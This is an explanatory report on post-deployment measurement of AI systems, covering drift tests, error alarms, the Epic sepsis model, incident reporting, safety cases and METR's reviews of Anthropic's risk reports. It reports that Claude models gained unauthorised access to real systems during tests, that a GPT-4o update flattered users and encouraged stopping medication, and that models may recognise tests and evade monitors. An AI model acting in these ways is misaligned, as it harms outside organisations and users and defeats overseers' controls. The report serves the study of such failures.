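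Comparing sessions with and without a control doesn't fully isolate the control's effect. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Because the sessions had been flagged, these are not rates for ordinary use. People may also choose different modes for different kinds of work, which could account for part of the gap.

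### Clio and the privacy of ordinary conversations

A filter can record only what its designers thought to look for. To find other problems, a company has to examine ordinary conversations, many of which are private. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, since the times and details of an AI agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues.

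Anthropic's Clio lets staff study usage without reading the conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, and software groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. Analysts see a description of each remaining group and its size. With a system like this, the recruitment vendor could discover that hundreds of recruiters had started asking its tool to guess applicants' ages, even without a filter for such requests.

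The protection makes Clio's results less detailed. Clio's creators, quoted by Rao and colleagues, call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". In the example of a million requests, the five that got past the filter might concern five different subjects. A minimum group size large enough to protect individuals would then hide all five. Clio is therefore better suited to finding common, unexpected uses than to measuring a filter's recall for rare harms.

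Clio's creators also caution that its findings may not apply to other AI systems, whose abilities and users may be very different. The recruitment vendor would therefore have to analyse its own customers' conversations, if its contracts let it keep them. OpenAI has promised some customers that it won't retain their data, so it can't always explain in detail why its monitor stopped a conversation.

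## Measuring drift, outcomes and incidents in operation

Drift is a change after release in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the correct answers. For example, a hiring tool can get worse even if nobody modifies it, because the applicants and the jobs change.

Suppose the employer opens an office near a university and starts to get more applications from new graduates. This is input drift, a change in the distribution of applications, P(*X*). The vendor can detect it by comparing the new CVs with the old ones.

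Now suppose the same sorts of people keep applying, but the employer has switched to a different programming language, so some CVs that deserved an interview last year no longer do. This is concept drift, a change in P(*Y*|*X*), where *Y* is the correct decision on application *X*. Comparing this year's CVs with last year's can't reveal it, because the CVs haven't changed. To detect it, someone has to establish which applicants now deserve an interview.

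Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, added artificial drift to a fraud-detection dataset of about 590,000 transactions. A combination of checks that used no labels detected the drift every time the inputs changed, but never when only the link between inputs and fraud changed. Fraudsters exploit this blind spot by changing their methods while keeping their transactions looking ordinary.

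### Testing for input drift

The most common check in financial services, according to Solozobov, is the population stability index (PSI). A vendor could calculate it as follows:

1. Choose a number that describes each application, such as years of experience.
2. Divide the applications in the test set into bands and record the share in each band, *e*ᵢ.
3. Record the share of this month's applications in the same bands, *a*ᵢ.
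4. Calculate PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ).
5. Investigate if the result is above a threshold, typically 0.2.

In this invented example, the PSI is just high enough to raise an alarm.

| Years of experience | Test set | This month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| 3–5 | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| 6–10 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Over 10 | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

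The employer has the current applications and the vendor has the test set, but they need to exchange only the percentages.

A fixed threshold does not adjust for sample size. With these four bands, the weekly PSI would exceed 0.2 by chance in roughly a quarter of weeks if there were 20 applicants a week, but almost never if there were 100. Checking many inputs at once also produces false alarms. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates the gradual decline of a mental-health classifier. In that simulation, a monitor of 22 inputs gave occasional alerts unrelated to the real drift. A separate test of the three most important inputs found no change in them, although the model was getting worse.

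*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, cautions that shifts in the data don't always affect a model's performance, so even a genuine alarm may not matter. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds that the size of a shift is a poor guide to the damage. A fault that empties a whole group of columns might have little effect, while a short delay in updating one other input could do serious harm.

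The alarm also doesn't identify the cause. If recorded experience falls, the employer may be attracting younger applicants, or the software that reads CVs may have started to miss older jobs. The vendor may need to retrain the model in the first case, but should repair the software in the second.

### A sequential alarm for errors

Once correct answers start to come in, the vendor can track the error rate directly. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up small signs of trouble until they are too large to ignore. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, give the standard formula:

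*U*ᵢ = max(0, *U*ᵢ₋₁ + *X*ᵢ − μ₀ − *K*), with *U*₀ = 0.

Here *X*ᵢ is 1 if decision *i* was wrong and 0 if it was right, and μ₀ is the normal error rate. *K* is half the smallest increase that the vendor wants to detect quickly. The alarm goes off when *U* exceeds the limit *H*.

Suppose the tool normally gets 5 per cent of decisions wrong and the vendor wants to detect a rise to 8 per cent. Then μ₀ is 0.05 and *K* is 0.015, so each wrong decision adds 0.935 to *U* and each right one subtracts 0.065, though *U* never falls below zero. At the normal error rate, the subtractions outweigh the additions and *U* keeps returning to zero, but at 8 per cent it tends to climb.

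Raising *H* reduces false alarms but slows detection. By an approximate calculation, a chart with *H* at 5 would give a false alarm about once in 1,600 cases and detect the rise to 8 per cent after about 220 cases on average. If the vendor learns the right answer in 20 cases a week, the chart would give a false alarm about every 80 weeks and detect the rise in about 11 weeks.

Franck and colleagues adapted the chart to monitor calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates. Their version needs only the predictions and the outcomes, so an operator can run it without access to the model's internals.

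### The cost of slow labels

An alternative to the chart is to collect a fixed number of labelled cases and test once whether accuracy has fallen. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its statistics handbook, derives a formula for the number of cases from the normal approximation to the binomial distribution. The one-sided version, as in Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, can be written

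*n* = [(*z*₁₋α √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₁₋β √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²,

where *p*₀ is the old accuracy and *p*₁ the new one. To detect a fall from 95 to 92 per cent with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real fall, the two *z* values are 1.645 and 0.842. The formula gives 383 cases.

Suppose the tool decides 1,000 applications a week. A three-point fall in accuracy means 30 extra wrong decisions a week until someone notices.

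| Cases labelled per week | Weeks to reach 383 | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 575 |
| 50 | 8 | 230 |
| 100 | 4 | 115 |

The vendor pays for 383 labels in every row, so for this one test, labelling faster prevents mistakes without requiring more labels. But a vendor that labels continuously will pay more over a year at the faster rate.

The table assumes that each label is available immediately, as when a recruiter reads the CV. If the vendor instead waits six months to see how a new hire performs, it would get an answer from 20 labels a week after about 45 weeks and 1,350 extra wrong decisions. The vendor would also have no outcomes for rejected applicants.

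The CUSUM chart needs fewer cases on average, but this is partly because it gives more false alarms. If accuracy did not change over 383 cases, the chart would have about a one in five chance of giving a false alarm, compared with one in 20 for the single test.

Delays of months are common in other fields too. Leest and colleagues note that a bank may learn of a loan default only months after approving the loan, and may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested an alarm based on outcomes, which went off soon after the model began to decline if labels were available instantly. When labels were delayed by months to years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm never went off before the simulation ended.

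### Estimating accuracy without labels

Researchers have therefore tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called Average Thresholded Confidence:

1. Run the model on labelled data from before release and record its confidence in each answer.
2. Find the confidence level *t* at which the share of answers below *t* equals the model's error rate.
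3. In operation, use the share of answers below *t* as the estimated error rate.

For example, if the tool got 50 of 1,000 labelled CVs wrong, *t* is set so that 50 of those answers fall below it. If 80 of this month's 1,000 answers fall below *t*, the estimated accuracy is 92 per cent. In tests on image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

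The estimate can fail badly under concept drift. After the employer switches programming languages, the tool may report the same confidence for CVs that list the old one, so the estimate would stay at 95 per cent while the real accuracy fell. Solozobov describes the same weakness in a popular open-source method that calculates expected performance from a model's predicted probabilities. The method typically overestimates performance when the link between inputs and correct answers changes.

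Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift, because the same unlabelled data are compatible with different accuracies. Every method therefore relies on an assumption about what changed.

Leest and colleagues showed how much harm a wrong assumption can do, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. In one scenario, more customers were inactive. In another, a software fault recorded zero activity for half of the customers, whatever they had done. The researchers then estimated the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of the model's warnings that are correct.

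| What changed | Average error if the estimate assumes no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded data (software fault) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting gives more weight to old, labelled customers who resemble the current ones. It assumes people with the same recorded activity are as likely to leave as before. Optimal transport pairs each current customer with an old one and uses the old customer's label, which assumes the recorded data changed but the outcomes did not. Each method worked well when its assumption was true. When both kinds of change happened together, the operator would have done better to assume the score had not changed.

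Leest and colleagues propose reproducing each change separately on the labelled data, which generally improved the estimates in their experiments. This requires records of what went wrong in the data pipeline, so the organisation that runs the pipeline is best placed to do it. The method doesn't help if customers with the same true behaviour become more likely to leave than before.

### Developers' figures and field results

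In 2018 Epic Systems, a US hospital software company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The tool raised alerts in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis.

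The gap may reflect different ways of measuring sepsis rather than drift. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a stricter clinical definition and excluded scores produced after the clinician had intervened, since an alert about a patient already under treatment is of little use. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

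Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same tool with AUROCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so the developer's figures held up much better this time. However, to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one health system would have to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital therefore still needs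 its own measurements to choose a threshold and plan for false alarms.

The AUROCs also leave out some patients. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan and about 10 per cent at Emory Healthcare.

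A tool in use can also affect the outcomes researchers use to judge it. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the tool look more accurate. The share of patients with sepsis didn't change significantly after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests the effect was small.

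Language models are harder to check in this way because they do many tasks, most of which have no recorded outcome. OpenAI's comparison of forecast and actual misbehaviour, described earlier, is a partial exception. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, warn that real questions often differ dramatically from those in academic test sets, and that people change how they ask as they get used to a model. They propose that product developers track drift and stability, while the organisations that adopt the product check its safety in clinical work and how people use it.

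### Incident databases and user reports

Some failures come to light only because users complain. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts that users soon posted examples of the model endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication, a problem OpenAI had not identified in advance. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

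Dai and colleagues think it helped that the examples were easy to share and often funny. Reports on Reddit of people developing "spiritual delusions" after long conversations with ChatGPT did not lead to comparable public action, although that problem was also harder to fix. A flaw may never attract attention if it affects few people or if examples of it are not interesting enough to share.

Incident databases collect cases more systematically. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news stories worldwide. A vendor can learn from them about kinds of harm it hadn't thought to test for. But Rao and colleagues report that each database uses its own criteria, and a participant in their workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Dai and colleagues add that the entries cover every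 sort of AI system and often describe how an organisation used a system rather than how the system failed. An analyst can use the databases to count reported incidents by type and severity, but can learn little from them about any particular model.

The more basic weakness, as with the US reports of self-driving crashes, is that a count of reports doesn't measure how often problems are reported relative to use. If one hiring tool receives 30 complaints in 3 million applications and another receives 10 in 100,000, the second has fewer complaints but ten times the complaint rate.

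A complaint rate depends on how often people report harm as well as how often harm occurs. The expected number of reports is *N* × *p* × *r*, where *N* is the number of uses, *p* the chance of harm in each and *r* the share of harms that people report. Reports may double because a tool has become more dangerous or more popular, or because a newspaper has told people where to complain. The system provider usually knows *N*, but *p* and *r* are hard to separate.

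### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a more structured system, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a specific AI system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action, such as withdrawing an update. The administrator could be the company that runs the system, an organisation that uses it or an outside body. The company has the most information and can fix the problem, but it may ignore or hide the findings. An outside body has to use publicity or legal pressure to get problems fixed, and its funding is often uncertain.

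The model for this is VAERS, the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. A single report proves little, so analysts look for side effects that are reported unusually often. After doctors noticed cases of myocarditis (heart inflammation) following COVID-19 vaccination, analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk appeared limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the US consumer finance regulator's complaints database, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned. Researchers have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted.

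The main objection is that the people who report are not a random sample of those affected. Some affected people don't know they can report or find it too much trouble, while other people may organise to flood the system with complaints. Different groups also report at different rates. A participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues expected only unhappy people to answer automated surveys.

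One response is to assume a limit on how much reporting rates can differ between groups. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 older applicants and 20 of every 1,000 younger applicants report an unfair rejection. If older applicants are at most 1.5 times as likely to report an unfair rejection, they are unfairly rejected at least 1.33 times as often. If they could be twice as likely to report one, both groups might be unfairly rejected equally often. The conclusion depends on the assumed limit, which can't be confirmed from the reports alone.

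The administrator can also investigate a sample of the reports to estimate how many are justified. This would not show how many harms went unreported, which could be a large number in hiring.

A field study avoids much of this problem by following a defined group of people or uses and recording what happens to all of them. Wong and colleagues could calculate rates because they knew about every eligible visit, including those without an alert. But such studies are slow, and the vendor may replace the model before a study is even approved. Wong and colleagues' last data came from March 2025, and their results appeared in February 2026. A participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained that organisations can take months to approve even a study exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

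## Combining test results with operating data

A vendor that tests its tool before release and checks samples of the tool's output afterwards has two estimates of the same failure rate, and they may differ widely. In an invented example, the recruitment tool summarises each CV and sometimes credits an applicant with a qualification they don't have. The vendor found no errors of this kind in 3,000 test CVs. After release, recruiters checked a random sample of 2,000 summaries against the CVs and found 20 errors of this kind.

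### Updating a failure rate

Bayesian updating is a standard way to combine evidence of this kind. It starts with a prior, which says how plausible each possible failure rate is before any results come in, and revises it with the results. The usual prior for a failure rate is a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It gives each rate *p* a weight proportional to

*p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹,

and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

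If the cases are independent, the probability of *k* failures in *n* cases is proportional to *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the Beta(*a*, *b*) prior. The exponents add, so the result is another Beta distribution, Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). The vendor only has to add the number of failures to *a* and the number of successes to *b*.

Suppose the vendor starts from Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The 3,000 clean tests update it to Beta(1, 3,001). The mean is 1/3,002, or 0.033 per cent. There is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the same limit the 3/*n* rule gives.

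The mean depends heavily on the prior when there are no failures. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice, would give 0.017 per cent, about half as much as the uniform prior. With 20 failures, the prior hardly matters. The live cases alone give 1.05 per cent with the uniform prior and 1.02 per cent with Beta(0.5, 0.5).

### When tests and use disagree

The vendor can pool all 5,000 cases, ignore the tests, or do something in between, such as counting each test as a tenth of a live case.

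| Treatment of the 3,000 tests | Distribution | Estimated failure rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts as a full case | Beta(21, 4,981) | 0.42% | 0.26–0.62% |
| Each counts as a tenth of a case | Beta(21, 2,281) | 0.91% | 0.57–1.34% |
| Ignored | Beta(21, 1,981) | 1.05% | 0.65–1.54% |

If the vendor had promised a failure rate below 0.5 per cent, it could claim success only by using full pooling. The fully pooled estimate is the most misleading, but it looks the most precise because its range is the narrowest.

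Pooling makes sense only if the tests and the live cases have the same failure rate, which the vendor can check first. Tests make up 60 per cent of the cases, so if the rates were the same, each failure would have a 60 per cent chance of occurring in the tests. The probability that all 20 would occur in live use is about one in 100 million. The tests and the live cases therefore have different failure rates, and averaging them hides the risk to real applicants.

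The middle option, which statisticians call a power prior, multiplies the test counts by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is hard to justify. A record of how well earlier tests predicted live results would help, like the one OpenAI built by comparing its forecasts with the rates it later observed. The vendor should also fix the weight before it sees the live data, because afterwards it could pick a weight to get any estimate between 0.42 and 1.05 per cent. If the test CVs were easier than the real ones, any weight above zero still biases the estimate downwards.

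It's better to find out what the tests left out. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 live CVs were scans of paper documents, that all 20 errors were in those scans, and that the test set contained only digital files. The tests are still good evidence about digital CVs, for which there were no failures in 4,800 cases, counting the live ones. But they provide no evidence about scans, which the live data suggest fail about 10 per cent of the time. An employer that gets 30 per cent of its CVs as scans should expect errors in about 3 per cent of summaries, which is far above any figure in the table.

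### What the records have to contain

The vendor could trace the errors to scans only because it knew the format of each CV. Lin and colleagues argue that records collected for monitoring or legal compliance often lack this kind of information, so they can't support comparisons between systems or claims about how safe a system is. This can be a problem even when the records are accurate.

California's reports on self-driving cars show that even a denominator isn't enough to compare companies fairly. Companies testing on public roads had to report their mileage and their disengagements (interruptions of automated driving), which together give a rate of disengagements per mile. But each company chose its own routes, vehicles and testing strategy, so a company that stuck to quiet streets could look better than one that practised in heavy traffic. The reports also left out some testing in other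 states, on private roads and in simulation. California's motor vehicle department describes them as records of each company's activity rather than a comparison.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", written before anyone interprets the data. It states the claim the evaluator wants to make, the number of opportunities for failure and their conditions, how events were recorded, who had access to the data, and who chose the comparison. The contract is a list of requirements rather than a statistical method, and the paper doesn't test it on a new dataset. With a contract, the vendor still wouldn't know how much weight to give its tests, but someone would have had to ask what kinds of CV the tests covered.

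Most of the work comes before release, because information that nobody recorded may be impossible to recover. The recruitment vendor needs a record for every application, including the uneventful ones. Each record should show the versions of the model and instructions, the type of job, the file format, what the filters did, and whether a person checked the result and, if so, why they chose that case. The employer has to supply some of this information. Most of these fields reveal little about the applicant, so they are easier to keep than the CV.

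Anthropic's search for security incidents in 2026 shows that missing records can hide an incident. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered that set while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it.

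It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of an internet connection and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. A dependable record of which runs were online would presumably have made most of this work unnecessary. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but finding all four known cases is weak evidence of recall, because a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time.

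### From the first threshold to a retest

Before either sees any results, the vendor and the employer should agree on what counts as a failure, the highest acceptable failure rate, and how many cases they will check. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend that clinical and development teams set such thresholds together for each phase of a health product, based on that product's risks rather than a universal cut-off. In hiring, a joint decision would draw on the vendor's knowledge of what it can measure and the employer's knowledge of the consequences of an error.

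Next, the vendor runs a silent trial of the tool on the employer's real applications, while recruiters work as usual and never see its output. This would have exposed the problem with scans before it affected anyone. The recruiters will also interview some people whom the tool would have rejected, so the employer can find out whether those people were any good. The employer will lose this information once recruiters rely on the tool to choose whom to interview.

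A silent trial can't show how recruiters behave once they have the summaries, for example whether they stop reading the CVs. To find out, the vendor needs a staged release, in which it gives the tool a small share of the work and increases the share if the results stay within the limit. With 20,000 applications a month and errors in 1 per cent of summaries, a full release would produce 200 faulty summaries in the first month. A release covering 5 per cent of applications would produce about 10 among 1,000. If recruiters check all 1,000, 10 errors are enough to signal a problem, because a tool with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent would produce 10 or more only about 3 per cent of the time.

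The vendor should pick the applications for the first stage at random. If it starts with customers who volunteer, it may get technology companies whose applicants all send digital files. A small first stage also can't rule out rare harms, since even 1,000 cases without harm rule out only rates above 0.3 per cent.

After full release, the employer keeps checking a random sample, using the error definition and written instructions that the vendor's experts used for the test set. If the vendor counted invented qualifications and the employer counts complaints, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the tool or from the way errors were counted.

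The two companies also need to decide what result will trigger a retest. Suppose the employer checks 400 summaries a month and five errors trigger an alarm. At the permitted error rate of 0.5 per cent, there would be a false alarm in about one month in 20. At 1 per cent, the alarm would go off in about 37 per cent of months, so the companies would typically take two or three months to detect a doubled error rate. An alarm for drift in the inputs, such as a rising share of scanned CVs, may go off sooner. When either alarm goes off, the employer can send the affected CVs back to human readers while the vendor reruns its tests. If the vendor traces the fault to the model, it has to raise it with the developer.

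The vendor should then add live failures to the test set, after removing personal details and checking that it is allowed to keep the records. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want monitoring findings to influence the requirements, training and evaluation of the next version, though they note that this may be harder when separate organisations hold the data. The vendor should keep these failures, like other hard cases, separate from its random sample of CVs and use them to check that old faults haven't returned.

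A known change to the system should trigger a retest even if the monitor shows nothing unusual. How much of the testing to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | Who knows first | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Developer | The whole product, including accuracy, bias and filters, followed by another silent trial; the developer also rechecks its probes |
| New instructions to the model | Vendor | The full test set and matched CVs |
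| New company description or selection criteria | Employer | Matched CVs with the new text, and a sample of that employer's past applications |
| New tool, such as the power to send email | Vendor | Permission checks, planted attacks, and any task in which the new tool's results reach the model |
| New filter threshold | Whoever runs the filter | The filter's recall and false-positive rate |

A change of model needs the broadest retest because it can alter anything. The matched-CV studies found that it can even change the direction of a bias. The party that has to run the tests often doesn't know about the change. An employer, for example, won't learn that its vendor has switched models unless the contract requires the vendor to say so.

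Live data from before a model change still have some value. The vendor can treat 2,000 checked summaries from the previous model as it treated the tests, counting each one for less than a live case from the current model. It then faces the same problem of choosing a weight.

### The safety case

A failure rate alone doesn't show that a system is safe enough to use. To show that, engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable for a particular use. The safety case breaks the main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions.

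For the recruitment tool, the main claim might be that fewer than 0.5 per cent of summaries contain an invented qualification. One supporting claim is that the rate on digital CVs is below 0.1 per cent, based on the 4,800 clean cases. Another is that an input filter diverts 98 per cent of scans to a human reader, based on scans the vendor planted in the queue. If a tenth of CVs are scans and the tool gets 10 per cent of scans wrong, the scans that get past the filter add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall error rate.

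The main claim depends heavily on the filter. If a change in scanning software meant that the filter caught only half of the scans, the missed scans would add 0.5 points and the main claim would fail, even though every test result for the model still held. The weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. An outside reviewer can check each step but may not notice a danger that the author left out.

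Anthropic has published arguments of this kind about the risk that its models might act against human wishes. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of such actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the case in eight claims. Several rely on what Anthropic learned before deployment. For example, it considers the models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. Others rely on controls during use, including monitoring, isolated environments and review of code changes. Anthropic says these controls are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has pervasive misalignment that Anthropic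 has missed.

Several layers of protection can make a disaster very unlikely, provided they don't fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2 per cent chance of having harmful aims, a harmful model has a 10 per cent chance of getting through testing, and one that does has a 20 per cent chance of getting past the controls. If testing and controls fail independently, the chance of all three happening is 0.04 per cent. But a model clever enough to recognise a test may also recognise a monitor. If every harmful model that got through testing also got past the controls, the chance would be 0.2 per cent, five times as high.

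### METR's review of Anthropic's case

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's October assessment of this argument. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models as of July was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

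They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is the more damaging criticism, because a method that would produce a low estimate whether or not the risk was low provides almost no evidence. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent sure that the risk is low, and the method would produce a low estimate 95 per cent of the time if the risk were low and 80 per cent of the time if it weren't. After seeing a low estimate, the reader should be only about 83 per cent sure.

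Jurkovic and colleagues had seen monitoring examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There may be good reasons to withhold such examples, since a list of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But a careful outsider with only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring.

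The same report disclosed a failure in another control. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of the document by ai.rud.is, Anthropic had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it raised its assessment of some chemical and biological risks. No test of the classifiers before release could have revealed that.

Anthropic deserves some credit here. It claimed only that the risk was low, not that it had ruled out misalignment, and METR agreed. Its argument draws on the limits of the models' abilities, which METR found most persuasive, as well as on alignment tests. The report lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and may have stronger covert capabilities. Anthropic also raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic,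 2026) attributes the cybersecurity incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, when Anthropic could have blamed the faulty set-up alone.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same.

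METR's earlier reviews relied on evidence from after release. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR based its confidence partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. That is some evidence, but by Littlewood and Strigini's rule, it gives only even odds of another equally long period without one, unless there are other reasons for trust. The tests could be one such reason, but METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic was that the model's awareness of being evaluated may have weakened them.

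Evidence from after release mattered even more in a review that METR (2026) published in May. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone, but accepted it because its own evaluations and the absence of any public reports of the model automating a key field supported it. Anthropic was right, but the evidence in its report didn't show this, and the absence of public reports could count as evidence only once people were using the model.

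A developer that argues from limited ability also has to make the argument again for every stronger model. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic gave the reviewers a private version of its August report and extensive other unpublished data. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. As ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, meaning the models scored too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress.

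In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risk than the current practice of assessing a single model at its public release. An assessment at public release can come too late to cover a company's internal use of the model, and some of the claims in Anthropic's August report are about its own staff's use of its models.

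## How the NIST framework and ISO standards assign measurement

Anthropic and METR could agree between themselves on what METR would review, and a recruitment vendor and an employer can divide their measurements by contract. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, offer general guidance on this. Both cover measurement before and after release, but neither specifies which company should do it.

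NIST released its framework on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- Under Govern, an organisation writes its policies, decides how much risk it will tolerate and assigns responsibilities.
- Under Map, it describes what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, and makes a first decision about whether to go ahead.
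- Under Measure, it tests the system for those risks before release and keeps checking during use.
- Under Manage, it decides what to do about each risk, from accepting it to switching the system off, and prepares for incidents.

Govern applies throughout. NIST expects most organisations to go on to Map and then to Measure or Manage, and to repeat the process as the system and its uses change. The recruitment vendor, for example, would list CVs with hidden text under Map and test for them under Measure.

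### Sorting the Measure outcomes

NIST breaks each function down into numbered outcomes, and Measure has 22 of them. The table sorts twelve of these by when an organisation would mainly do the work, and suggests who could do it in the hiring example. Both the sorting and the suggestions are interpretations, since NIST doesn't specify a stage for most of these outcomes or assign any of them to a particular company.

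| Stage | Measure outcome | Who could do it in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly before release | 2.1: documentation of test sets, metrics and tools | Developer and vendor, each for its own tests |
| | 2.3: performance in conditions similar to actual use | Vendor, with text from the employer |
| | 2.5: evidence that the system is valid and reliable, and the limits of that evidence | Vendor |
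| | 2.9: explanation of the model, and interpretation of its output in context | Developer for the model, vendor and employer for the context |
| | 2.11: fairness and bias | Vendor for error rates, employer for selection rates |
| Mainly in operation | 2.4: monitoring of behaviour in production | Vendor |
| | 3.1: tracking of known, unanticipated and emerging risks | Vendor and employer |
| | 3.3: ways for users and affected people to report problems and appeal | Employer |
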